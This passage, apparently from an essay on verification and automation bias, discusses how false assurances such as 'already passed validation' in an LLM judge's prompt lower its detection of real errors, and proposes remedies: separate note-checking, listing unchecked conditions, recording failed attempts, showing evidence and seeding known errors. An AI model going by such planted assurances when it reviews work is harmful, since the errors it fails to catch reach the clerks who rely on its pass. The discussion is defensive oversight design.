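The false assurances reduced the share of real holes found by 11 percentage points for one model. In a follow-up, they reduced it by 13 to 19 points for four of the seven models. The false alarms never reduced accuracy significantly, and they often raised it, because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. The false assurances often didn't prompt the models to look.

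An invoice program could easily create this situation by including a statement in its judge's prompt that the record has "already passed validation". Prompt instructions did not reliably solve the problem, and the best one failed when Liu and Gao tried it on new data. Checking each note against the code in a separate call, then showing the model which notes were false, worked better. This raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points for one model. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and may have been due to chance.

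### Reporting a pass as the claim it tested

The cheapest remedy is to replace "verified" with the conditions that held. For an invoice that passed the six conditions, the clerk's screen could show:

```
PASSED on attempt 2 of 3
  due date is not before invoice date
  lines + tax = total
  tax and total match the scanned page
  supplier matches the purchase order
NOT CHECKED
  individual prices, exact due date, earlier payment
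ATTEMPT 1 FAILED: total did not match the page
```

With the list of unchecked items, the clerk knows where to look. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of how people use AI advice, reports that people in three domains got better at checking for a system's errors when they were told where it tends to fail. General warnings that a system "can make mistakes" don't include that information.

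The label should also link to a record of what the program checked and when, including the versions of the generator and the check. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-written course materials that an expert had checked, found that students relied on the "verified" label instead of checking the materials themselves. That was reasonable while a tutor they knew did the checking, but the label could remain after the checking became cursory or a new model changed the kinds of errors in the materials. For a runtime check, the record would show if the error rates on file were measured on an earlier version of the generator.

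The record of failed attempts matters because, as the retry calculations showed, an output that passes on a later attempt is often less likely to be right. Rae and Alexander call repeating a test until it gives a good result "double dipping", and found it in the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. The drilling crew tested the cement seal at the bottom of an oil well by lowering the pressure in a pipe and seeing whether it rose again. It rose in three tests, a sign that the seal was leaking. The crew decided that something else was squeezing the pipe, ran a different version of the test and accepted the result. A record of only that last result would have shown a pass. The well blew out, and 11 people died.

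A program should also report "could not check" separately from a pass or a failure, and treat it as a reason to block the output. The Gemini CLI enforcer would then have returned an error, and the guards behind it could have worked as intended.

Showing the evidence often works better than explaining the verdict. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people judge AI-generated answers about documents. Model-written explanations and relevant source passages both saved time over searching the whole document, but the explanations made people rely more on the answers and spot fewer of the wrong ones. For simple checks, the passages were a good compromise. For an invoice, that means showing the extracted total next to the part of the scan where the total appears. More explanation may please users without helping them. In Kamei and colleagues' experiment, people ranked the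 version with explanations as the most useful but scored no higher with it than with coloured highlights alone.

For important payments, the clerk can judge the record before seeing the check's result. Cymek tested this arrangement with pairs of inspectors, in which the second didn't see the first one's marks. Neither inspector reduced their effort, and together they found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for people working alone. The drawback is that the clerk has to read every record in full.

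The company can also measure whether its own tick lowers scrutiny. Airports add fake images of weapons to luggage scans, which helps screeners find the rare real ones. Similarly, the company could add known false accepts to the clerks' queue, half with the tick and half without, and remove them before payment. If clerks catch the same share of both, the tick isn't making them less careful. If they catch fewer with the tick, the company can compare those extra misses with the errors that the check blocks and the clerks would have missed. The company would need about 200 errors of each kind to reliably distinguish a catch rate of 70% from one of 57%. A small company would take a long time to collect that many, but even 20 of each could reveal a clerk who has stopped reading records with a tick.
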